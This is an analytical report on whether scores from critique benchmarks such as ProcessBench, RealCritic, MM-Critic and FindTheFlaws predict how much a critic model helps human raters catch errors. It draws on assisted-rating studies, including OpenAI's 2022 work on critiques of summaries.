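# Whether critique benchmark scores predict how much a critic helps human raters

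## What a benchmark score and a rater's results each measure

A critic is a language model that writes comments on the flaws in an answer, usually one from another language model. Its comments on one answer form a critique, which may claim one or more flaws. Developers can run a critic as an automatic check or show its critiques to a rater, a person who judges the quality or correctness of a model's output.

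Developers train language models partly on the judgements of human raters, who grade or compare answers. Training pushes the model toward the kind of answer raters approve of, so if they cannot tell a sound answer from a flawed one, it rewards whatever looks good to them. This is already a practical problem. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had paid raters judge whether 1,918 sentences from a chatbot were accurate. Working alone, the raters were right 75.1% of the time on average, while a fact-checking model with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. One response is to give raters a model that points out flaws or takes over part of the checking, which Jain, Bridgers and colleagues call rater assistance.

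Someone who cannot find a flaw may still benefit from a model's claim to have found one. The usual explanation is that judging the claim is easier than finding the flaw. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a key assumption of the approach and gives the example of software, where confirming a reported bug takes less work than looking for one.

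An assisted-rating study tests whether a critic's help works by comparing raters who have it with raters who do not. In one experiment by Saunders and colleagues, people wrote summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Raters found that flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time when they saw a model's critiques. The catch rate is the share of real errors that a rater finds, and the uplift is the gain from assistance, here 18 percentage points.

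Such studies are slow and expensive, so developers mostly compare critics on critique benchmarks. A critique benchmark is a fixed set of answers with a rule for scoring a critic's critiques of them. Benchmarks differ a good deal in design, but they all score the critic without a human user. A benchmark's predictive validity is how well its scores forecast the outcome it is meant to stand for, which here is how many real errors raters catch when they use the critic. No published study appears to have both ranked several critics on a public benchmark and measured how much each one helps raters, so most of the evidence on predictive validity is indirect.

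### From critique to verdict

For a critic to help a rater reach a correct verdict on a flawed answer, the critic has to find the flaw and state it clearly enough for the rater to locate it. The rater then has to read the claim, check it against the answer, and decide whether to accept it. A benchmark measures whether the critic finds the flaw and, depending on its design, how clearly the critic states it, but not how the rater handles the claim.

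A critic's performance can be described by its recall, which is the share of real errors it points out, and its precision, which is the share of its claimed flaws that are real. The claimed flaws that aren't real are false alarms. A critic that objects to everything can have high recall but very low precision. Many rankings combine the two into an F1 score, which equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it drops sharply when either one is low.

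The rater's part needs more terms. A rough formula for the result is:

assisted catch rate = h(1 − d) + (1 − h) · m · a

Here h is the rater's catch rate without help, and d is the share of those catches the rater drops by deferring to the critic, for instance because it raised no objection. m is the critic's recall on the errors the rater misses, and a is the rate at which the rater accepts valid critiques of those errors. The formula is a simplification made for this report. It treats an error as either caught or missed and leaves out time, fatigue and false alarms.

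The catch rate depends on m, the critic's recall on errors the rater would have missed, rather than on the critic's overall recall. When a critic points out an error that the rater would have caught anyway, its benchmark score rises but the catch rate doesn't change, though the critique may save time or stop the rater from second-guessing a correct objection.

Research on advice-taking uses measures similar to a and d. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes two of them. Relative AI-reliance is how often people who start out wrong switch when the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is how often people who start out right hold firm when the advice is wrong. The first is nearly the same as a. The second is less closely related to d, because a rater can lose a correct catch this way only where the critic is silent or mistaken, so d depends on the critic's gaps as well as the rater's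 firmness. Both measures require a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice, so a study that shows raters critiques from the start can measure the total uplift but cannot split it into these parts.

Radiology has dealt with m and a for much longer, because hospitals have used software that marks suspicious spots on chest X-rays. *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography* (De Boo, van Hoorn and colleagues, 2012) cites two studies in which such software correctly marked 35% and 47% of the tumours that radiologists had missed. These percentages are values of m. The paper also cites a study of how readers responded to the marks. Readers dismissed 46 of the 59 correct marks on tumours they had overlooked, which puts a at about 0.22. Multiplying m by a suggests that the software would recover roughly one missed tumour in ten, though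 this is a crude estimate because the figures come from different studies.

De Boo and colleagues then ran their own experiment, with six readers and 140 X-rays. On its own the software found 32 of 56 nodules, but it had no significant effect on the readers' results, even after they had received feedback on how they were using it. Of the 32 correct marks that readers dismissed, 25 were on faint nodules. Nodules that were hard to see were also hard to confirm once the software had circled them, which casts some doubt on the assumption that checking is easier than finding. A written critique can include a reason, which a circle cannot, so the value of a may well be higher for critics than for X-ray software, but this still needs to be measured.

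Field data from deployed critics can mix these terms together. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that programmers at OpenAI change their code after 52.7% of an automated reviewer's comments. The other 47.3% could be false alarms that the programmers rightly ignored or real problems that they wrongly dismissed, and the figure alone isn't enough to tell which.

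### Two hypothetical critics

Suppose a set of answers contains 100 errors, one per flawed answer. Raters working alone catch 60 of them, so h = 0.6. They never give up a correct catch (d = 0), and they accept 90% of valid critiques (a = 0.9). Critic A finds 80 of the errors and critic B finds 60, so A would score well above B on a benchmark that measured recall. But the raters already catch 58 of the errors A finds, so A finds only 22 of the 40 they miss. B finds 30 of the errors they already catch and 30 of those they miss.

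| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found, of 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Found among the 60 that raters catch alone | 58 | 30 |
| Found among the 40 that raters miss | 22 | 30 |
| m | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Errors caught by raters with the critic | 79.8 | 87 |

The raters find 60 + 22 × 0.9 = 79.8 errors with A and 60 + 30 × 0.9 = 87 with B, so B helps more even though its score is lower.

B is unusual because it does better on the errors people miss than on the ones they catch. Measurements of models and people on the same questions show the opposite tendency. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) uses judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 safety-related items and compares the majority view of three raters with a model's answer. The people were right on 62.5% of items and the model on 65.3%. The paper's breakdown implies that the model was right on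 about 80% of the items people got right, but on only about 41% of the items people got wrong. Applying this result to critics is an inference, since the study measured verdicts on questions rather than critiques, but it suggests that a critic's overall recall will usually be higher than its m.

A less unusual critic than B can also score lower than A and help raters more. Suppose a critic finds 40 of the 60 errors raters catch and 24 of the 40 they miss. Like most critics, it finds a larger share of the errors raters catch (67%) than of those they miss (60%). It scores 64 to A's 80, but raters using it would reach 81.6 errors, slightly more than with A. A helps less because its misses are concentrated among the errors raters also miss. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), a study of people deciding with a model's advice, reports an example of this. Gains from assistance were relatively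 small in the one task where the model's errors correlated much more strongly with people's.

B's lead is also fragile. It depends on raters accepting B's valid critiques as readily as A's, and if acceptance of B's fell from 90% to below 66%, A would help more. B also misses 30 of the errors that raters catch alone, while A misses only 2. If raters deferred to the critic when it flagged nothing, and so dropped about a quarter of these catches, B's advantage would disappear. People do over-rely on assistants, so assuming no deference (d = 0) favors B.

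### False alarms and their price

So far the raters have seen only flawed answers. If they also see 900 sound ones, and A raises a false alarm on 5% of them and B on 20%, A raises 45 false alarms and B raises 180. If raters accept 30% of these false alarms, they wrongly reject 13.5 sound answers with A and 54 with B.

B leads to 7.2 more caught errors and 40.5 more wrongful rejections than A. B is the better critic if missing an error does more than about 5.6 times as much harm as rejecting a sound answer, and otherwise A is. That ratio is easy to believe for a security flaw in a bank's software, but not for a clumsy sentence in a summary. A benchmark score can't determine which critic is better, because that depends on what the ratings are for. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) concludes more generally that the most accurate AI is not necessarily the best teammate, and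 proposes that developers train a model for the expected value of the team's decisions, including the effort of checking its advice.

Checking a finding takes effort even when the rater gets the verdict right. Trębacz and colleagues decide whether a reviewer should show a finding by multiplying the chance that it is correct by what it would save, then subtracting both the effort of checking it and the chance that it is wrong times the damage a false alarm does. On that basis they gave up some recall for higher precision, reasoning that people stop using a noisy tool. They also keep this reviewer separate from the automatic checks they use in training, where over-sensitivity is acceptable. A critic that suits one of these jobs may be a poor choice for the other.

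A detector tuned for recall helped people more than one tuned for precision in an experiment on a different kind of task. In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*, Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023) had 78 professional annotators mark every face in a set of videos so that the faces could be blurred. Some worked alone, some with a high-precision detector, and some with a high-recall detector. Without human correction, the high-recall detector had the lower F1 score (90.9% against 93.4%). After annotators corrected the output, the F1 scores were nearly equal (96.8% against 96.9%). Annotators with the high-recall detector reached higher recall and took 20% less time than those with the high-precision detector (0.73 hours per video against 0.91).

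In this measured case, the helper with the lower standalone score was the better one to work with, although it drew boxes around faces and did not write critiques. It was better because an annotator can delete a false track with two mouse clicks, while drawing a missing face by hand across many frames is slow. A false claim about a large codebase can take far longer to dismiss, which probably explains much of why Trębacz and colleagues preferred missing some problems to raising more false claims.

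### How common the errors are

In the example one answer in ten is flawed. Changing that proportion, with everything else fixed, changes the comparison a great deal.

| Flawed answers per 1,000 | Precision of A | Precision of B | Extra errors caught with B | Extra sound answers rejected with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94% | 75% | 36 | 22.5 |
| 100 | 64% | 25% | 7.2 | 40.5 |
| 10 | 14% | 3% | 0.7 | 44.6 |

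The critics are the same in every row. When half the answers are flawed, three in four of B's objections are valid, so B looks like a sensible choice. When one in a hundred is flawed, 97% of B's objections are false, and a rater is unlikely to keep reading them with much care. So a precision figure from a benchmark applies only to work with a similar share of errors, and the assumption that a stays at 0.9 becomes less plausible as errors get rarer.

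The unaided catch rate probably changes too, because people tend to miss things more often when they are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of trials, 16% when they appeared in 10%, and 30% when they appeared in 1%. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, and later had six radiologists read all 100 in a test session. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the same cancers in normal screening. People checking text for errors plausibly behave like people searching images, but this is an inference.

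If they do, the ranking of the two critics can flip again. Suppose boredom lowers the raters' unaided catch rate from 60% to 30%, with the new misses spread evenly over the errors they used to catch. A is very good at finding those errors, so it now finds 51 of the 70 that the raters miss, against 45 for B, and the assisted totals become 75.9 with A and 70.5 with B. The two critics help equally when the unaided catch rate is about 43%. For a rater who catches nothing alone, m equals the critic's overall recall, and the benchmark order is right as long as raters accept valid critiques from both critics equally often. An assisted-rating study that put errors in half its items, and so kept its raters alert, could therefore favour B, while the same raters would catch more errors with A in routine work where errors are rare.

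## How critique benchmarks score a critic

Two good critics may word the same objection differently or object to different flaws, so a program can't mark critiques against a single answer key. Benchmark designers instead score something easier to check, such as the step number the critic gives for the first error, the critique's similarity to a reference text, or a corrected answer. Their choice determines how much of the rater formula the score reflects.

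### Locating the first wrong step

In the simplest design, the critic returns only a number. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, written step by step by 12 open models, and experts marked the first wrong step in each. The critic receives the problem and the numbered steps, and must return the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if it finds none. In one item, a model has to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. It correctly reduces 568 to 208, then uses cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign. The critic gets credit only for naming that step. Later steps don't count, because it is hard to say whether a valid calculation from a false premise is right or wrong.

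The score combines two accuracies. E is the share of flawed solutions where the critic names the right step, and S is the share of sound solutions that it passes as sound:

F1 = 2 × E × S / (E + S)

This differs from the F1 of precision and recall in the previous section. Neither E nor S depends on how common errors are, which is useful because about 65% of ProcessBench solutions are flawed and routine work may contain far fewer errors. But the formula can still give the higher score to a critic that a rater would not prefer. The table below applies two models' results on OlympiadBench, one of the harder problem sets, to 1,000 answers of which 100 are flawed.

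| | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | QwQ-32B-Preview |
|---|---|---|
| E, accuracy on flawed solutions | 38.7% | 61.4% |
| S, accuracy on sound solutions | 92.6% | 54.6% |
| F1 | 54.6 | 57.8 |
| Errors located, of 100 | 39 | 61 |
| False alarms on 900 sound answers | 67 | 409 |

Qwen2.5-72B's score is 2 × 38.7 × 92.6 / (38.7 + 92.6) = 54.6. QwQ scores higher, but in this batch it would raise about 15 extra false alarms for each extra error it located. Someone checking mostly correct work would probably prefer Qwen2.5-72B despite its lower score.

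Near Qwen2.5-72B's results, a one-point gain in E offsets a loss of (S/E)², or about 5.7, points in S. In the batch of 1,000 answers, a critic could therefore locate one more error, raise roughly 50 more false alarms, and keep about the same F1. Zheng and colleagues chose F1 to balance models that object too much against models that can't find errors, which is a reasonable aim for a general test. But this ratio comes from the arithmetic of the harmonic mean and doesn't reflect how much a false alarm hinders a rater.

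A model can also score well on ProcessBench without writing a critique, because the benchmark is also used to test process reward models, which give each step a score and write no text. One that Zheng and colleagues trained averaged 56.5 across the four problem sets, ahead of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which wrote out its assessment and averaged 52.7. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still uses the benchmark this way, and counts the first step scored below 0.5 as the model's predicted error. ProcessBench therefore measures recall, including whether the critic locates the error correctly, and penalises false alarms on sound solutions. It measures almost nothing about *a*, the rate at which raters accept valid critiques, because it ignores the explanation that would have to persuade them.

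OpenAI's o1-mini had the best score in the original paper, 87.9, while GPT-4o scored 61.9. These scores are from 2024, for an earlier generation of models. o1-mini scored 93.2 on the school-level problems, so current models may well score too close to the maximum there for the test to rank them.

ProcessBench doesn't record which errors an unaided rater would catch, so its scores can't separate m, the critic's recall on errors that raters miss, from overall recall. It does contain errors that a hurried rater who checked only the final answer would miss. In the hardest problem set, 51.8% of the solutions with a correct final answer had a wrong step, compared with 3.5% in the school-level set.

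The benchmark probably leaves out many of the errors that people find hardest. The annotators had doctoral-level mathematical expertise and could see reference solutions, yet the first three experts agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed solutions that the team kept from the hardest set. When the first three disagreed, the team added up to two more experts, and it discarded the solution if no three of the five agreed. It discarded about 30% of solutions for this reason. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the mix of problems. If experts can't agree on where a solution goes wrong, an ordinary rater is unlikely to find the error alone, so a good critic could help most with these solutions.

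In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small critic and tested it on three mathematics sets that use the same scoring rule: ProcessBench, MR-GSM8K (1,418 solutions) and PRM800K (2,664). They first trained the model to imitate about 4,500 long, careful critiques, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct final judgement and 0 otherwise. The average F1 rose from 34.1 for the original model to 54.1 after the first stage and 67.1 after the second, compared with 58.2 for GPT-4o. The second stage rewarded exactly what the benchmarks measure and did not reward critiques that a reader could follow, so the gain from 54.1 to 67.1 is weak evidence of a gain for raters.

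### Grading the text of the critique

CriticEval (Lan et al., 2024) also assesses what the critic writes. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) describes it as covering nine domains, including traditional language tasks, reasoning and coding. It sets four tasks: give feedback on one response, compare two responses, revise a response using feedback, and evaluate feedback. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li et al., 2025) puts its size at 3,608 items and lists a numerical score for the response as part of the critic's output.

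Only the first two of these tasks resemble what a critic does for a rater. Revising a response is a separate skill, and evaluating feedback is closer to the rater's job of deciding whether a claimed flaw is real. A model could be good at evaluating feedback and still be poor at finding flaws. The feedback results are therefore likely to be more useful for predicting uplift than any average over the four tasks.

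*MM-CRITIC* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to grade critiques on tasks that involve images. The critic receives a question and another model's response, and it must give a verdict on the response and write a critique. For each response, GPT-4o wrote a reference critique using the correct answer and a scoring checklist. Every reference critique has a fixed mark of 8 out of 10. GPT-4.1 compares the critic's critique with the reference and gives it a mark from 0 to 10. A critic's critique score is its average mark, and its critique accuracy is the share of its verdicts that are right.

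These two measures rank the critics differently. In the 2025 results, o4-mini had the highest accuracy (90.0%), but its average mark of 7.93 was lower than those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, with Gemini first at 8.51. Without rater data, we can't know which ranking better predicts how much a critic helps human raters.

Zeng and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 tends to favour longer, more elaborate critiques, which is some reason to distrust the marks. The 32-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL had nearly equal accuracy (82.9% and 83.4%), yet the smaller model's average mark was 8.22 and the larger model's was 6.91. The smaller model may write better critiques, or it may just write longer ones. Raters have to read the extra text, so writing longer critiques could raise a critic's mark while slowing raters down.

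The judge also has more information than a rater, because it can compare the critic's claim with a reference that GPT-4o wrote with access to the answer. A rater has only the critique and the response. A high score suggests that the critique is accurate and complete by that standard, but it doesn't show that someone without the answer would believe it. People may reject most correct feedback, as the radiologists did with correct marks on tumours they had overlooked. This design therefore measures recall and some of the clarity that should raise a, but it doesn't measure a directly.

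One finding from MM-Critic bears indirectly on how much critics help raters. Critics scored lowest when critiquing responses of middling quality, and they had particular trouble choosing between a middling response and a good one. Raters presumably struggle with the same cases, since obvious failures are easy for everyone to spot. If so, critics are weakest where raters most need help, and an average score over all responses doesn't show this.

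### Scoring the correction

Tang and colleagues built RealCritic on the idea that a critique is useful if it leads to a better answer, whatever a judge thinks of its wording. They did so after finding problems with verdict-based scoring. CriticBench, an older benchmark, treats a critique as good if its verdict on the solution is right. When Tang and colleagues had people grade critiques from CriticBench, 26% of all the critiques had a correct verdict but poor analysis. Their breakdown implies that the graders rated 68% of the critiques with a correct verdict as high quality, compared with 78% of those with a wrong one. The difference may be due to chance, but these results give no sign that critiques with correct verdicts are better.

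RealCritic gives the critic a question and a solution from another model. The critic writes a critique and then a corrected solution, and its score is the share of corrected solutions with the right final answer. About half of the supplied solutions are already right, so a critic that changed nothing would score about 50%. The best of the six models tested, o1-mini, scored 65.6%, and GPT-4o scored 55.1%. On one set of graduate-level science questions, all six scored below 50%. Developers have long since replaced these models, too.

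This score resembles uplift in that it compares results before and after the critique and penalises a critic for making correct answers wrong, but the critic makes the correction itself. No second party has to understand the critique or decide whether to accept it, so the score has no *a* term.

The critic may also reach the right answer by solving the problem itself. Tang and colleagues tried to prevent this with careful prompts and a check on the output. A Qwen model that specialises in mathematics scored 58.7% as a critic, but 67.6% when it answered the same questions with no solution to critique. The second score is higher than any model's score as a critic, so the model would have ranked first on the critique test if it had been able to ignore the supplied solutions.

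In another experiment, Yang and colleagues gave their critic's output to a separate model, which is closer to a rater's situation. One of two Qwen models answered the MATH500 problem set, then revised the solutions that the critic judged wrong.

| Source of the critiques | Accuracy of the 7B solver | Accuracy of the 72B solver |
|---|---|---|
| None (before revision) | 74.0% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, without critic training | 72.2% | 76.2% |
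| DeepCritic | 77.2% | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 80.0% | 83.4% |

Critiques from the model without critic training made both solvers slightly worse, while DeepCritic's made both better. With DeepCritic's critiques, the smaller solver corrected about 18% of its wrong answers and the larger one about 30%. These rates are not strictly comparable because the two solvers made different errors, but the difference fits the view that uplift depends on the user as well as the critic.

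The last row shows why this kind of score is hard to interpret. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a lower average F1 than DeepCritic on the error-finding tests (63.4 against 67.1), yet solvers did better with its critiques. Yang and colleagues found that the model often ignored the instruction to stop at the first error, worked through to the end and revealed the correct answer, so they set its results apart. A leaked answer might help a rater, at least when it is right, but it would do so by replacing the rater's judgement rather than informing it.

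Results were more discouraging on JETTS, a benchmark for language models that judge other models' outputs, where the judges' written critiques were ineffective in guiding generators to better responses. The untrained critic in Yang and colleagues' experiment fits that result but DeepCritic doesn't, so models may need specific training to write critiques that another model can use. These results don't transfer directly to people, because a generator has to repair the answer, whereas a rater only has to recognise that it is wrong. A critique that points to the flaw without saying how to fix it may be enough for a rater, so critiques that fail on JETTS could still help raters.

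### Flaws that experts have annotated

FindTheFlaws is a collection of five datasets for research on overseeing AI systems. Recchia and colleagues built it because earlier oversight studies had mostly checked whether a judge reached the right verdict, and much less often whether the judge had found the flaw. The critic receives a question and a long solution, labels the solution correct or flawed, and describes any error. One score counts correct labels, and the other comes from a Claude model that compares the critic's description of the error with an expert's note. The collection tests recall and explanation accuracy in a wider range of subjects than the mathematics tests.

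Some of the errors are natural, meaning a model made them unprompted, and others were inserted on purpose. The medical set, Adversarial MedQA, has natural errors. It pairs 319 exam questions, chosen so that GPT-4 got 80% of them wrong, with GPT-4's explanations. Two clinicians answered each question and assessed each explanation, spending a median of 29 minutes per question. CELS covers contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. It contains 452 arguments by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were prompted to argue for opposite answers to the same question. At least two specialists reviewed every sentence of the arguments.

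In Modified TheoremQA, GPT-4 inserted errors into solutions to university-level problems, and the team checked and revised the results by hand. Python650 has 648 programming problems, each with one program. About half of the programs are correct, and the rest contain a subtle bug that GPT-4 inserted. The team confirmed each bug by running tests and kept only those that GPT-4 failed to notice when asked to check the program. Each program comes with one argument that it works and one that it doesn't, and two programmers assessed both. OpenAI's CriticGPT project, discussed in a later section, also used inserted bugs.

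GPQA Diamond Plus, the science set, is the most relevant to m. Experts, most of them with a PhD in the subject, revised or rewrote GPT-4's flawed solutions so that the errors would deceive a non-expert, even one with time to search the internet. No other dataset in this section has errors designed to deceive people. If non-experts miss nearly all of these errors, a critic's overall recall on this set nearly equals its m for those raters. The medical and programming sets instead favour items that were hard for GPT-4, and the errors that fooled a model in 2024 may not be the ones that fool people.

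Like ProcessBench, FindTheFlaws sets aside much of what experts dispute. It flagged 97 of the 319 medical questions as unreliable because neither clinician had reached the official answer. In the surgery arguments, the two reviewers disagreed on 479 of 2,383 sentences, about a fifth, and the scoring leaves these out. Excluding disputed items is sensible if a benchmark needs firm labels, but it also removes the cases where a rater would have to weigh a debatable objection. Such cases are likely to be common in advice or research reviews.

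### What the items are about

The benchmarks vary in design, but their subject matter is more similar than that variety might suggest. The table counts solutions or arguments, and its figures for FindTheFlaws cover the items that the conference version of *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) lists as reliable.

| Benchmark | Domains | Items | Share that is mathematics, code or multiple choice |
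|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | Mathematics, from school to Olympiad level | 3,400 | 100% mathematics |
| DeepCritic's test sets (including ProcessBench) | Mathematics | 7,482 | 100% mathematics |
| RealCritic | Mathematics, science and general exam questions | 2,093 | 64% mathematics, 36% multiple choice |
| FindTheFlaws | Medicine, science, mathematics, code, law, Lojban | 2,432 | 52% code, 25% multiple choice, 8% mathematics and related subjects |
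| CriticEval | Nine, including language tasks, reasoning and code | 3,608 | Part |
| MM-Critic | Eight types of task, many with images | 4,471 | Part |

The remaining 15% of FindTheFlaws is CELS, where every question has two possible answers. So every item in the first four rows starts from a problem with a definite answer or a program that either works or fails. Tang and colleagues call their mathematics questions open-ended because the solver writes an answer instead of picking one from a list. CriticEval and MM-Critic also include other kinds of tasks, and some MM-Critic questions have reference answers but no single correct answer.

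The mathematics items also come from only a few problem collections. ProcessBench and RealCritic both draw on GSM8K, MATH and OlympiadBench, and MR-GSM8K draws on GSM8K. If two of these benchmarks rank critics in the same order, that agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they test the critics on much the same material.

### The part people played

None of these benchmarks appears to measure how raters perform when they use the critiques. Experts labelled the errors in ProcessBench and FindTheFlaws. For some of the FindTheFlaws datasets, experts also took the same test as the models, which gives a baseline for humans working alone. Tang and colleagues' graders came closest to a rater's role, because they read critiques and judged their quality.

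Grading a critique differs from using one, because a grader judges the critique, while a rater judges the answer and can ignore the critique. Someone might give a high score to a clear, well-argued critique without noticing that its claim is false, and the same person, working as a rater, would then reject a sound answer because of it.

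## OpenAI's 2022 study of critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues had some people grade a model's critiques and others use critiques to find flaws in summaries. Their study therefore includes both measurements needed to test predictive validity on an open-ended task, although it never combines them. OpenAI published the work in June 2022, less than six months before it released ChatGPT, and the critics were GPT-3-style models that had learned to critique by imitating people. Current models almost certainly write better critiques, so the catch rates below are a poor guide to what a critic can do today. The findings about raters, and about how the two measurements relate, are less dated.

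### The task and the help

The task was to summarise one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a short story or the duties of a government office, in a paragraph or less. The texts were stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, mostly news. The task was open-ended because many different summaries were acceptable and no program could check them.

In the main experiment, each rater received a question and one answer, and listed every flaw they could think of. The team's best model wrote one answer to each question, and a person wrote two more, one honest and one misleading. The misleading answer contained a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect, and its writer recorded what the flaw was. Six raters worked on each question, two per answer, one with help and one without.

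The help consisted of eight critiques from the best model. The model also scored each critique for helpfulness by estimating the probability that a person would call it valid and helpful. Raters saw the critiques with their scores, in order of score and with duplicates removed. They could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it, though they edited only 15.3% of those they adopted.

Saunders and colleagues used fairly long texts (roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words) to increase the effect of assistance. They also told raters to read only as much of the text as they needed. A rater who read everything closely would presumably miss fewer flaws without help, and so gain less from the same critic. Even with the longer texts, the task was not very hard. People need about ten minutes to evaluate a summary, according to OpenAI's overview of the work, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*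 (2022).

### What the raters found

Raters caught 45% of planted flaws with help and 27% without, each with a standard error of 5 points. The difference is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain. In the rater formula, if h is 0.27 and raters dropped none of their own correct catches, then m × a = 0.18 / 0.73, or about 0.25. On that assumption, the critiques helped raters catch roughly one in four of the flaws they would otherwise have missed. These averages aren't enough to estimate m and a separately. However, the team released the critiques that raters saw, the ones they adopted and the planted flaws, so someone could count how often a critique named the flaw and the rater ignored it.

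One text was about Andrew Birkin. According to the misleading answer, he was reckless "before he moved into a silver bus". The rater without help wrote only that the response misconstrued some details. The rater with help adopted a critique that the text mentions no such move, which is specific enough to check.

The model's critiques did not help on a question about the Isle of Man's Treasury. The misleading answer left out that the duties it listed were only a small part of the total, and both the rater with critiques and the rater without them missed this. The rater with critiques adopted one about something else, although the model had given that critique a helpfulness score of only 0.04.

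The people who wrote the misleading answers also judged whether each flaw the raters listed was valid. They accepted 73% of the flaws listed without help and 71% of those listed with it, so help did not make raters noticeably less accurate. But raters with help listed more flaws of both kinds. Valid flaws rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per answer, and invalid ones, calculated from the percentages, rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

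On answers from the model, raters found at least one flaw in 54% of cases without help and 78% with it, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. This condition is closest to a critic's intended use because the errors are natural. It is also weaker evidence, because the team had no independent record of the flaws in these answers, and raters who accepted reported flaws that weren't real would have produced the same rise. Saunders and colleagues planted flaws in other answers to address this. For future work, they suggested harder tasks with more objective answers, including code, which OpenAI later studied with CriticGPT.

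Raters also marked how serious each flaw was. The largest increase was in minor flaws, with smaller increases in major and critical ones. Most of the model's critiques complained that the summary left something out. People may well need help finding omissions, since participants in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) detected them less reliably than contradictions or invented facts when they looked for errors in a model's reasoning about moral questions. But every summary leaves something out, so a critic can almost always validly complain about an omission, whether or not the complaint deserves a rater's time.

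An earlier trial varied the number of critiques that raters saw:

| Model critiques shown | Flaws listed per answer | Minutes per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 6.27 |
| Four | 1.06 | 5.82 |
| Eight | 1.31 | 6.26 |

Showing raters eight critiques instead of four raised the gain from 0.32 to 0.57 flaws per answer, and raters did not clearly take longer than when working alone. Nothing suggests that the critic was any better when raters saw eight critiques. A benchmark that grades critiques one at a time would give it the same score in both cases, so how much a critic helps raters depends partly on how many critiques they see, which such a benchmark does not measure.

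### How people graded the critiques

Saunders and colleagues measured a critic's quality by the share of its critiques that people judged helpful, meaning that the critique pointed out a legitimate shortcoming. The helpfulness score, by contrast, is the model's prediction of that judgement.

OpenAI compared five models, each critiquing its own answers. Larger models wrote helpful critiques more often, even though their answers were harder to fault. The share of answers in which people found no flaw was under 15% for the weakest models and over 30% for the best. The best model's critiques were helpful more often than those of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model that follows instructions, but less often than human critiques.

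This measure has an advantage over most of the benchmarks in the previous section because a person decides whether to accept the critique, so it captures part of a, raters' acceptance of valid critiques. But it is closer to precision than to recall, and it can reward a critic for repeating the same small point. One summary contained the word "principals" where it should have had "principles". After duplicates were removed, the model had five critiques of this summary, all about that word. Graders marked three of them as helpful, which gives the critic a 60% helpfulness rate for pointing out one spelling mistake. For a summary about Noël Oakeshott's family, graders marked six of eight critiques as helpful, and all six asked for more detail about her children.

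The main results also cover only answers in which people had found a flaw themselves. This restriction is reasonable, since a critic can't usefully criticise a perfect answer, but it excludes answers whose flaws people missed entirely, where a critic could help most. Saunders and colleagues also report the trend without this filter, but that figure mixes faultless answers with answers whose flaws went unnoticed, so it can't isolate m either.

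When two people compared the same critiques, they agreed on which was more helpful about 75% of the time, no more often than they agreed on which answer was better. The approach depends on the assumption that judging a critique is much easier than judging an answer, in which case one would expect more agreement on critiques. The comparison doesn't support that assumption, but it isn't conclusive, because two critiques can be equally valid and people may differ on which matters more.

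### Only one critic helped the raters

The share of helpful critiques rose across five models, but all the assistance in the main experiment came from the best one. The study therefore did not test whether critics with a higher share of helpful critiques help raters more.

A weaker critic might have helped raters almost as much if they could skip its bad critiques quickly, or much less than its grade suggested if those critiques led them to stop reading. Giving raters critiques from two or three of the other models would have begun to show how a critic's grade relates to how much it helps.

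The closest evidence is in an appendix, where the team used critiques to choose between answers to the same question. A person rated how valid and severe each answer's critique was, and the team kept the answer with the less severe critique. This worked better when the critique had the highest helpfulness score of eight than when the model wrote only one, and better still when the person reviewed all eight. Among critiques from a single model, those with higher scores therefore seemed more useful for judging answers. However, people only rated the critiques, and the team used a fixed rule to choose the answer. A rater who reads a critique and then forms an opinion of the answer might choose differently.

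Saunders and colleagues also had models revise their own answers using critiques. Revisions based on critiques with high helpfulness scores seemed to be better than revisions made without a critique, though the results were noisy and small models gained little or nothing. Like the results for the two solvers in the DeepCritic experiment, these results show how well models use critiques, which may differ from how well people use them.

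### Choosing between two answers

Before asking raters to list flaws, the team had tried critiques on a different task, in which raters chose the better of two answers. This is closer to how developers would use a critic in training. The team counted a choice as correct if it matched the combined judgement of five people working without help. Human-written critiques improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Model-written critiques brought small gains that were within the noise. The critiques also made comparisons faster, but the team abandoned the experiment because detecting effects on accuracy took too much labelling.

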